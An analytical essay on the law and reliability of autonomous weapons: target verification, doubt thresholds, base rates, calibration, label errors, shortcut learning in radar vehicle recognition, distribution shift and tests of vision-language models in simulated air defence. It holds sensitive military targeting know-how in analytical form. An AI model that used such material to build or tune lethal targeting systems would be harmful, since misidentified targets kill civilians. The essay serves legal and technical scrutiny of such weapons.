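A weapon can select the wrong target even if it doesn't use learned features. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in 2004.

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its programmed criteria included how an object was flying and whether it answered an electronic request to identify itself as friendly. The criteria covered a wide range of flight paths because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Tornado's path fell within that range as it descended towards its airfield. The aircraft also failed to answer the identification request, probably because of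 a power fault that its crew didn't know about. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The mistake was in identifying the object on the screen, which wasn't a missile, and not in applying the law. An enemy missile diving at a radar is about as clear a military objective as exists, and the criteria for recognising one were factual and concerned an immediate threat. This should reduce confidence in the idea that an object's course makes the intent behind it obvious. A missile's course normally does, but someone first has to know that the object is a missile.

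The other factual parts of verification were weak too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less information about the airspace than they should have had. They had trained mainly on generic threats and had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The missing reply was also poor evidence of hostility, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would no more reply than an enemy missile would.

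The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and launched the interceptor themselves. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile. Those who set the criteria beforehand could most easily have prevented the deaths, because they had time to ask which missiles Iraq had and what else would be flying towards the battery.

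### Whether a machine can make a legal determination

The ICRC argues that people can't delegate the decision about whether an attack is lawful to "machine processes", because the rules on attacks address human beings, who remain accountable for applying them. Users must therefore judge every possible strike by the time they activate the weapon.

Sari objects that the ICRC can't easily separate legal determinations from the technical tasks it allows machines to perform. When the Harpy compares an emission with its library to the required confidence, it carries out part of what Article 57 requires. The comparison is technical, but its result determines whether a particular radar counts as part of a lawful category.

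Sari's main objection is that when a person activates the weapon, there is no specific target yet to verify. If verification includes a legal determination about the specific target, and only people may make such determinations, then nobody can lawfully use any weapon that selects its own target. The ICRC doesn't accept this conclusion, since it wants to ban some autonomous weapons and only restrict others. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC must give up the claim that people can never delegate legal determinations.

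Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept the conclusion that the ICRC avoids. In a 2016 chapter, they argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law of war requires attackers to exercise discretion, and automated systems can't. They draw on administrative law, where an official with a discretionary power generally may not bind himself to a rigid rule and then ignore the facts of each case. A commander who releases a weapon with a fixed target profile arguably does the same. Their position is consistent, but if it applies to every autonomous weapon, automatic missile defences are unlawful too. Few governments would give those up, and they seem to involve very little discretion anyway.

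The ICRC would do better to keep its claim and reply that a person can judge every member of a group without knowing which one will turn up. Suppose a naval commander knows that the only submarines in a certain strait today belong to the enemy and that nothing else there sounds like one. At noon he can judge that whatever triggers his weapon before two o'clock will be a lawful target. When the weapon detects a submarine at twenty past one, the detection shows that this object is one of those he has already judged. Knowing which submarine it is wouldn't change his legal conclusion.

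The ICRC's paper supports this reply. It says people must judge both whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's technical processes are sufficient for the attack to comply with the law. The restrictions it proposes, such as targets with a stable legal status, a small area and a short period, would realistically allow a commander to make such a judgement in advance. On this reading, the ICRC's claim rules out only weapons whose users can't judge in advance that every possible strike would be lawful.

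Sari could answer that Article 57 still requires verification of the actual submarine. The ICRC also says that attackers must keep their information up to date until they launch the attack and, where feasible, during it, and that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. But the ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation. Pre-attack verification would then be complete by activation, and a separate duty would apply afterwards to cancel or suspend the attack if its target turns out not to be a military objective. This is one reason the ICRC wants people to be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off.

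Much of the dispute therefore depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC points to a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when someone lays the mine. Another lawyer, Diego Mauri, holds that an attack begins when the weapon releases force against a selected target. His view better fits the wording of Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as "acts of violence", since no violence has occurred while a munition is still circling. The ICRC's view has a practical advantage, because the duty applies while a person can still perform it.

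The wording of Article 57 also supports Sari's position on delegation. It specifies who must comply but not which instruments they may use, and nobody thinks that a pilot breaks the rule by relying on radar to identify an aircraft. Damian Copeland, a specialist in weapons law, objects that some rules refer to human states of mind, such as the rule that people must presume an object is civilian when in doubt. Sari replies that a machine can implement this presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low. This seems right, provided that people have set the threshold sensibly and the confidence score reflects the relevant doubts. The Patriot's criteria, for example, gave the computer no way to account for the possibility that the "missile" was an aircraft coming in to land.

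Sari concludes that attackers may sometimes delegate all four parts of verification to a machine, if it can verify targets reliably enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. His two cases support only part of this conclusion, because in both of them people completed the legal characterisation before launch. They support letting a machine recognise things that people have already judged to be lawful targets, but they provide no evidence that a machine could decide whether an unfamiliar kind of object meets the definition, which was the hardest part of the judgement about the bridge and the television tower.

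The ICRC and Sari would reach different decisions about a weapon that could see whether a requisitioned lorry was carrying soldiers. The ICRC would not allow the weapon's release against lorries in general, because their status changes too easily. Sari might allow it if the weapon was reliable enough and people couldn't feasibly do better. He agrees that the law normally requires people's involvement where they can verify a target with more confidence than the machine. However, he would let the attacker take delay into account, and leave people out if waiting for them would destroy the military advantage. The ICRC says that choosing a very fast weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with a slower one.

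Governments haven't settled who must make the legal judgement. The CCW working text of June 2026 calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must be answerable for it.

### Civilians near the target

Even if a radar is verified as a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a commander releases a radar-hunting munition at noon and a radar parks beside a clinic at 12:30, the commander could not have weighed the danger to the clinic.

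Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target, so people can't fully comply with it when they activate the weapon. He sees three ways to comply afterwards. The weapon could send what it has detected to a person who makes the assessment, but this needs a working communications link and slows the attack. The weapon could make the assessment itself, but he accepts that current systems can't make the contextual and value-based judgements involved. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians or their property.

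Breaking off the attack would keep the machine's task closest to a factual one. The machine would need to recognise a clinic, or something that might be one, but not decide how many patients' deaths destroying a radar would justify. Sari warns that this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, since places without civilian property are much harder to find than places without civilians. Breaking off would also fail with a weapon like the Harpy if its only sensor detects radio emissions, because a clinic doesn't emit radio signals like a radar's.

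The ICRC would avoid the problem by allowing autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. It also insists that users consider a strike's indirect effects, such as the loss of water or electricity, which a weapon's camera would rarely reveal. A commander could take into account that a radar shares its power supply with a hospital three kilometres away, but only if someone had checked before the weapon was activated.

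### The choice not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that a machine could one day do all of this better than soldiers, but they still object to autonomous weapons. Verification and proportionality determine only whether an attacker may strike, because the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets without ever requiring them.

The main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, as retold by Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell didn't shoot, partly because someone holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". A weapon that had correctly verified that the man was an enemy soldier would have fired.

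Shany and Shereshevsky argue that soldiers are valuable because they can choose not to fire. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, on moral grounds or on a whim he can't explain, and they think this freedom preserves some of his humanity. It also lets the person he is aiming at hope that his death isn't already settled, and they regard this sense of an open future as part of human dignity. They give some weight to soldiers' compassion too, but don't rest their argument on it, acknowledging that soldiers also feel anger and fear and sometimes murder civilians because of them.

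Another argument is based on the structure of the law. An army that relies on soldiers doesn't kill everyone it lawfully could, because people hold back. Autonomous weapons might attack every lawful target they found. Deaths could then rise even if every strike were lawful.

Shany and Shereshevsky therefore want a person to be able to intervene during an engagement. They don't think it is enough that people designed the weapon and decided to release it. They concede that this requirement is hard to find in existing IHL, and look for support in the general principle of humanity and, with more confidence, in human rights law.

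Their worry about unlimited lawful killing depends partly on the target profile. If people write a profile narrower than the law, such as one that matches only guns that are firing, the weapon would spare many soldiers whom the law allows it to kill. Confining a weapon to factual threat criteria could therefore make it much more restrained. But that restraint would come from a rule written in advance, so the weapon would have spared the man with his trousers in his hands only if somebody had anticipated a case like his.

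The argument about choice also applies to some weapons more than others. An artillery crew firing at a grid reference twenty kilometres away never sees the people it may hit, and the shell can't change course to spare them, so much of modern war already lacks the moment Orwell describes. Still, someone chose that grid reference and could have decided against it. Like Kalpouzos's objection to coded law, the argument matters mainly for munitions that seek out people or crewed vehicles.

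Shany and Shereshevsky don't treat this argument as decisive. They accept that it could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and that it would be weaker against a machine able to imitate human restraint. They saw few signs that any state planned to build such a machine. A military buyer would have to pay for a weapon that sometimes spared lawful targets, and decide in advance how often it should.

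## How sure the weapon must be before it fires

Whoever sets a weapon's threshold has to decide how much doubt is too much.

Additional Protocol I has two rules on doubt. Under Article 50(1), attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), attackers who doubt whether a house, school, place of worship or other normally civilian object is contributing to military action must presume that it isn't. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects, especially those that would be military only by purpose or use. Doubt could therefore rule out an attack on a requisitioned lorry even if nobody could say what it was normally dedicated to.

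Neither article specifies how much doubt rules out an attack. The delegates who drafted the Protocol rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person is a civilian until his status is "otherwise established". They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. If any doubt at all ruled out an attack, hardly any attack would be lawful, so governments have set their own standards.

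### What governments require

Sari collects several national standards:

| Government | Standard |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | The target must be "more likely than not" lawful |
| France and Spain | The attacker needs "reasonable certainty" |
| United States | The attacker needs an honest and genuine belief, held in good faith and not based on "mere speculation" |

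Lawyers interpret these governments' positions differently. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the legal scholar Adil Haque groups France with the United Kingdom under "substantial doubt". He reads Spain's position as forbidding an attack if there is any doubt, and the Dutch position as similarly strict. He and Sari seem to rely on different documents, and a government's military manual may not match what it declared when it joined the Protocol.

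Under the British standard, the rule on doubt doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. This leaves some room for a soldier at a checkpoint to fire when he is unsure, but much less for an uncrewed munition, unless soldiers nearby depend on it for protection.

Until 2023, the US Department of Defense manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision introduced one, but without a fixed standard of proof. Geoffrey Corn, a former army intelligence officer who now teaches law, objects in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* that a presumption means little unless people know what is enough to overturn it. A jury could not usefully apply the presumption of innocence without knowing how much evidence a conviction needs. Corn also asks what happens when a commander honestly believes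 something that no reasonable commander would have believed.

An engineer can program "more likely than not" as a probability above 0.5, but the American standard of good faith requires an honest belief, and a machine has no beliefs. That standard can apply only to the people who release the weapon, and they might honestly believe that a poor weapon is good enough.

### Deriving a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an object is a lawful target. Let *B* be the benefit of striking it if it is one, and *C* the cost of striking it if it isn't, both compared with holding fire. On average, firing gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it does better than holding fire when

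*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9. If the two are equal, it is 0.5, which is Norway's "more likely than not". A ratio of 99 gives 0.99. No finite ratio gives a threshold of exactly 1, so a government that forbids attacks whenever there is any doubt is in effect treating a wrongful strike as a harm that no military gain could outweigh.

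The formula compares only firing now with not firing. A munition that can circle for another five minutes and look at a vehicle from the other side has a third option, which may be better than either even when *p* is 0.95. The duty of target verification requires attackers to take that option if it is feasible, regardless of the formula's result.

### Why the threshold is an evaluative judgement

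In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even scientists have to choose a threshold. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

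Suppose two officers agree that a vehicle is 92 per cent likely to be a rocket launcher. One thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, which sets the threshold at 90 per cent, so he would fire. The other thinks it is nineteen times as bad, which raises the threshold to 95 per cent, so he would not. They may disagree partly about facts, such as how many rockets the launcher would fire if it were not destroyed. But even if they agreed on the facts, they could still differ on how to weigh destroying a launcher against killing a civilian.

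Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such choices also arise earlier, when scientists describe their evidence. In her main example, a study of the chemical dioxin, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours in the same slides of rat liver. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while leaving them out makes regulators more likely to permit a harmful one. People who label training images face a similar choice when a vehicle is blurred. If they label every doubtful vehicle a launcher, the weapon will strike more readily at the same threshold.

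Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a scientist who reports only the probability that it is free of live virus lets each user apply a suitable standard. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and thought that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

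Jeffrey may be right that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, but an autonomous weapon can't do that. A decision-support system can display "launcher, 92 per cent" and let an officer decide whether to attack. A munition operating on its own must either dive or not, so it needs a threshold to determine whether the probability is high enough to attack.

People can still follow Jeffrey's advice before release. Engineers can tell a commander how often the weapon errs at each threshold, and the commander can choose one. That seems the right way to divide the work, but the commander has to choose for every object the weapon might find, and may choose a lower threshold under pressure.

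### Whether a valuable target justifies more doubt

As *B* rises, the threshold falls. Schmitt and Schauss think the law should work roughly this way, allowing attackers to accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. In their example, disrupting the enemy's command during a battle may justify an attack despite a significant chance of misidentification, but the same doubt might rule out attacking a low-ranking fighter.

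They compare the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, with the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the target is what the attacker thinks it is, whether the strike will kill or damage it, and whether that will produce the wider effect. If the target is a person, a strike is equally likely to kill him whoever he is, so the probability of killing him cancels out. This leaves the threshold formula, where *B* is the value of the effect multiplied by the probability that hitting the right target will produce it.

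In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues against this kind of balancing. Suppose that killing an insurgent commander would do nine times as much good as killing a civilian would do harm. Balancing would then lower the threshold to 0.1, so soldiers could deliberately shoot a man who is 90 per cent likely to be a civilian. Haque thinks this is plainly wrong, and that balancing allows it because it ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die.

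Haque would therefore set a minimum level of certainty. Soldiers may not deliberately kill someone, however valuable the target, unless they reasonably believe he is a combatant. In Just Security, Haque describes this minimum as a "clear preponderance of reliable evidence" that the target is military. Above that minimum, he lets the required certainty vary with the stakes. For example, soldiers who see three armed men need the most certainty if the men are not currently threatening anyone. They need less if the men seem about to attack a similar number of people, and only the minimum if the men seem about to attack many more.

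*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) also supports a minimum but sets it at a simple preponderance of the evidence. It argues that once the evidence passes that level, giving further weight to the difference between killing and letting die would count that difference twice.

Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque imports ideas from outside the law. They think their approach better reflects the law of proportionality, in which a larger military advantage can justify more harm to civilians. They are right that states and the ICRC let circumstances affect how certain an attacker must be, and Sari also thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold.

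But the comparison with proportionality is weak. That rule concerns bystanders near a target already identified as military, whereas a misidentified man is himself the target. Schmitt and Schauss also report that nobody seems to oppose a minimum level of certainty that rules out attacks based on speculation. Yet their formula doesn't contain one, so a large enough benefit would justify firing on almost any suspicion.

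Automation makes the lack of a minimum level of certainty more serious. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, because nobody can calculate the value of an attack's effect. They rely on competent commanders to have a sense of it. A munition has no such sense and can only apply its threshold mechanically. Designers could more easily build in a minimum level of certainty below which the weapon never fires, and let the commander raise the threshold for a particular mission but not lower it below that minimum.

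### How an accurate weapon can be wrong half the time

Whatever the threshold, the weapon needs a good estimate of *p*. Test results alone don't provide one, because *p* also depends on how common real targets are in the search area (the *base rate*).

Imagine a weapon that detects 95 per cent of rocket launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. It searches an area with 1,000 vehicles:

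| | 20 launchers in the area | 200 launchers in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 19 | 190 |
| Wrongful matches | About 20 of 980 | 16 of 800 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 49% | 92% |

The weapon is equally accurate in both areas. If the required probability is 0.9, a commander could trust its matches in the second area, but only about half of its matches in the first are correct. The share of correct matches reaches 90 per cent only with about 160 launchers. To reach that share with 20 launchers, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate to roughly 0.2 per cent.

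The commander has to rely on intelligence to estimate how many launchers are in the area, because tests on a range can't measure that. The estimate may be out of date an hour later if the launchers drive away while the farmers stay.

In the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former lawyer at the US State Department, describes a hypothetical drone that correctly identifies 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for them. He suggests flying it only at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked.

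Both measures help, although neither improves the drone's recognition. If its search area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 40 buses by day, it would select about 10 armoured vehicles and 4 buses. If the restrictions leave only 2 buses within its reach, it would select 0.2 buses on average, so about 98 per cent of its matches would be correct. Flying at night also lowers *C*, since a bus is unlikely to have children in it at two in the morning, although an empty bus is still a civilian object.

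Base rates also help explain why some evidence is worthless. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul and killed four people. According to Haque, analysts had watched 95 minutes of drone video in which unarmed men opened a gate for arriving vehicles, and had taken this for "access control" at an Islamic State building. But families open gates for cars too, and a sign that is equally common at homes and headquarters does not change the probability that a building is a headquarters.

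### When a score is not a probability

When the weapon fires, its classifier has given a score to one particular vehicle. A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match real frequencies, so that it correctly identifies nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9. Engineers can check this by grouping test images by score and counting the correct identifications in each group.

Training doesn't guarantee that a classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. A classifier that scored every launcher at 0.60 and every other vehicle at 0.55 would separate them perfectly, but neither score would be the true probability that a vehicle was a launcher. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks they tested were often overconfident, with scores higher than the share of answers they got right. They could correct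 much of this by dividing a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using examples kept out of training, before turning them into scores.

A corrected score can still be wrong if the base rate changes. Suppose launchers made up half the test images, and 90 per cent of the images that scored 0.9 showed launchers. A launcher is then nine times as likely as another vehicle to get that score. In the area with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, before the weapon scores it. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 per cent. A weapon with its threshold at 0.9 would therefore strike a vehicle that was about five times as likely to be something else as to be a launcher.

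Engineers can adjust the scores if they have a good estimate of the base rate, but calibration can also fail when conditions such as the weather change. Very high thresholds are hard to check. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of a weapon's matches are wrong, testers need about 300 matches with no errors.

### SKYNET

*SKYNET* (2012), a set of leaked slides from the US National Security Agency, describes using phone records to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. SKYNET was a surveillance program, not a weapon, but it shows how much a base rate can matter.

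The NSA had only seven known courier phones. It trained a classifier on the calling and travel patterns of six at a time, along with those of randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and tested whether the classifier could find the seventh. The agency reported a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent at a setting that missed half of the couriers. This rate fell to 0.008 per cent when it also trained the classifier on phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

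The agency wanted to search about 55 million phones, so even these low rates would produce many false alarms. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that a rate of 0.18 per cent would produce about 99,000. A rate of 0.008 per cent would still produce about 4,400. If Pakistan had, say, 1,000 such couriers, the better version would have found 500 of them, and about nine in ten of its matches would still have been wrong. The miss rate was also very uncertain, because it was based on only seven phones.

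The NSA also ranked the phones by score. Six of the 100 phones that the better version ranked highest were already under surveillance, 46 times as many as a random choice would have produced. That could make the ranking useful to an analyst deciding whom to investigate next. It would have been indefensible as a list of people to attack, because the ranking alone gave no good reason to think any one of the other 94 was a courier.

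Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the program. The NSA's slides don't support the title's claim, since they contain nothing about strikes and the NSA called its results preliminary.

The slides label Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera reporter, a member of a terrorist group because he had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore. Zaidan denied belonging to any such group. A reporter who interviews militants may travel much as their couriers do.

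## How a trained classifier departs from its criterion

Nobody writes down a trained classifier's rule, so the rule can differ from the criterion its designers had in mind, whatever threshold they set. For example, a munition meant to select enemy rocket launchers will select the wrong things on its first flight if training produced a rule closer to "long vehicle in a muddy field". Even if the rule starts out good, the enemy may change what its launchers look like, and the munition will then get worse at selecting them month by month. Engineers call this growing gap between what a system selects and the intended criterion *drift*.

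Better testing before release could catch a rule that is already wrong, but it cannot catch changes that happen after release.

### Labels that record guesses

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, and in war the people who write those labels can rarely inspect the vehicles up close. When an analyst labels a blurred shape under a net "launcher", the label records only what the analyst believed, but the classifier is trained as if that belief were true.

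Labels contain mistakes even in much easier conditions. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt and colleagues used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked people to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. In part of ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the figure was about 6 per cent.

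Labelling mistakes matter more when they follow a pattern. Suppose analysts label 1,000 images as launchers, but 100 of them show something else. If the 100 are a random mixture of buses, barns and shadows, training will largely average them out. If they are all mobile cranes with the boom folded down, the classifier will learn to classify such cranes as launchers. If the same analysts also labelled the test images, the test will count it as correct when the classifier calls a crane a launcher. The classifier could then get a perfect score even though one in ten of the vehicles it identifies as launchers is a crane, and only someone with independent knowledge of the vehicles would discover the error.

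When the targets are people, a training label can reflect a legal judgement as well as a guess. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that the training data for Lavender, a system that rates people as suspected militants, included civil defence workers.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes how training often produces a rule that works on the standard test but fails elsewhere, because it uses an easy feature that happened to accompany the right answer. If most pictures of launchers come from a winter offensive, for example, a classifier can learn to treat snow as evidence of a launcher. A popular story illustrates the same problem with an army's neural network that seemed to detect tanks among trees but had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on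 sunny ones. The writer Gwern Branwen traced many versions of this story and found no real experiment behind it.

The best evidence about vehicles comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from the radar echoes a moving aircraft receives and can see at night and through cloud. For over 25 years researchers have tested recognition programs on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR, and it identified 99.1 per cent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified 73.3 per cent of the vehicles, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

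Radar researchers have known since 2004 that a trained classifier can depart from its criterion. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that, for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, the part of the image showing the vehicle counted against the right answer.

The 73.3 per cent shows that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicle. It doesn't show that a network uses the ground when it can also see the vehicle. For that, Shaya turned to a newer set of radar images, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on images from a factory, a town and woodland:

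| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Networks trained without most of the background did eight points better in the new scenes, which is good evidence that the ordinary network had relied on it. But the background is only part of the problem, since the accuracy of these networks still fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent in the new scenes. Their images still included some ground, because Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide around vehicles that typically fit in a 45-pixel box. New surroundings may also change the echo from the vehicle itself, for example when a wall reflects part of the beam.

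Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single researcher, and the vehicles in its second experiment were cars, buses and lorries. But the fall in accuracy looks reliable, because official tests of comparable networks on the same image set gave 12.9 to 33.6 per cent.

When a weapon's classifier learns a shortcut, it replaces the criterion people approved with one they never considered. For example, if they approved "vehicle with launch tubes", the weapon might partly be selecting "vehicle parked where launchers used to park".

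### Equal scores from different rules

Two classifiers can follow different rules and still get the same test score, so the test can't be used to choose between them. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this *underspecification* in a 2020 paper. They trained groups of networks, varying only the random starting numbers within each group. Networks in the same group did almost equally well on ordinary tests but differed noticeably on harder ones, such as a test using eye scans from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

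Shaya found something similar with radar by comparing two networks, one first trained on ordinary photographs and the other, SARATR-X, on about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and the photograph-trained network 73.3 per cent, so the network with more radar training was better at using the ground to identify vehicles. An army that compared only the scores on the full images would miss this difference.

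The ranking of the two networks also depended on who trained them. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent and its rival 22.8 in Shaya's experiment, but SARATR-X led by 19.5 to 16.5 in the official tests. Shaya attributes the reversal to differences in the training procedure. So an army that retrains a classifier for a harmless reason, such as fitting it onto a cheaper chip, can't assume that it will behave as before in the field, even if its test score is identical.

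### Three ways the battlefield can change

Let *x* be what the sensor records and *y* what the object really is, such as "launcher" or "not a launcher". How often each combination occurs can be written in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*y*|*x*) *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x*|*y*) *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that an object is a launcher given its appearance, which a classifier's score is meant to estimate. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) groups changes by which of these terms they alter.

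In a *covariate shift*, *P*(*x*) changes while *P*(*y*|*x*) stays the same, for example when it starts to snow or the army fits a new camera. A launcher in snow is still a launcher, but the classifier was trained on few examples like it, so its estimate may be poor.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program performed poorly on data from an unfamiliar sensor. Its training data came from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and was searching for only one surface-to-surface missile. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its confidence was 90 per cent. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the test can't show which change mattered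 most.

Shaya's angle experiments are more informative because they kept the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy fell to 57 per cent, and at 45 degrees it was 26 per cent. Training at several angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

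Bad weather can also make a classifier less accurate. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the American decision-support system, identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, though the system may have improved since. It's also unclear whether newer radar networks stay accurate when conditions change. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which presents a successor to SARATR-X, acknowledges that its experiments don't establish robustness to a change of sensor or resolution, or to changes over time.

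Civilian classifiers have similar falls in accuracy. WILDS, a 2021 collection of tests built from real changes of place, time and equipment, showed them in tasks such as identifying animals in photos from a new camera.

In a *label shift*, the proportion of each kind of object, *P*(*y*), changes, but each kind looks the same as before. Suppose most of the launchers withdraw overnight and the farm lorries stay. The classifier still misses the same share of launchers and mistakes the same share of lorries for launchers, but a smaller share of its matches are correct because launchers are now rarer relative to lorries.

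In a *concept shift*, the same appearance comes to indicate something different, so *P*(*y*|*x*) changes even if *P*(*x*) hardly does. Imagine an area with 500 civilian lorries under canvas and 20 launchers in the open. The enemy covers ten of the launchers so well that no camera can tell them from the lorries. The probability that a canvas-covered vehicle is a launcher rises from zero to 10/510, or about 2 per cent. A munition with its threshold at 0.9 will attack none of the covered vehicles. Retraining can't help, because the images no longer contain the difference. To be sure of destroying the ten covered launchers, the munition would have to hit all 510 covered vehicles, or fifty civilian lorries for every launcher.

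Ukraine used such a disguise in June 2025, when it attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries. Other lorries with similar loads then looked more suspicious, although almost all carried ordinary freight.

### Telling civilian from hostile in a picture

Small drones are also hard to classify as civilian or military, because soldiers hang grenades from the same quadcopters that hobbyists use to take photographs. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), which simulates an air defence run by language models, includes such a quadcopter among the attackers so that a consumer airframe alone doesn't mark a drone as civilian.

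*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three small vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on a similar problem. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each simulated game, every contact had a 70 per cent chance of being a hostile drone, a 15 per cent chance of being a bird and a 15 per cent chance of being a civilian drone. The models saw a picture and planned which contacts to engage. They engaged birds at most once in 240 games, but each model engaged civilian drones dozens of times, sometimes over a hundred. Larger or newer models might do better, but no model could use a picture to distinguish two drones that differ only in what their owners intend.

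There seem to be few public tests of whether such models can tell fighters from civilians in pictures, and studies of text give only indirect evidence. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) had language models sort reports from Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles and violence against civilians. One model, Gemma, misclassified battles as violence against civilians at a rate of 11.25 per cent in Nigeria and 18.29 per cent in Cameroon, and never made the opposite mistake. A weapon that made this kind of error might spare fighters. A model trained specifically for such reports made the two mistakes about equally often, so the imbalance isn't inevitable.

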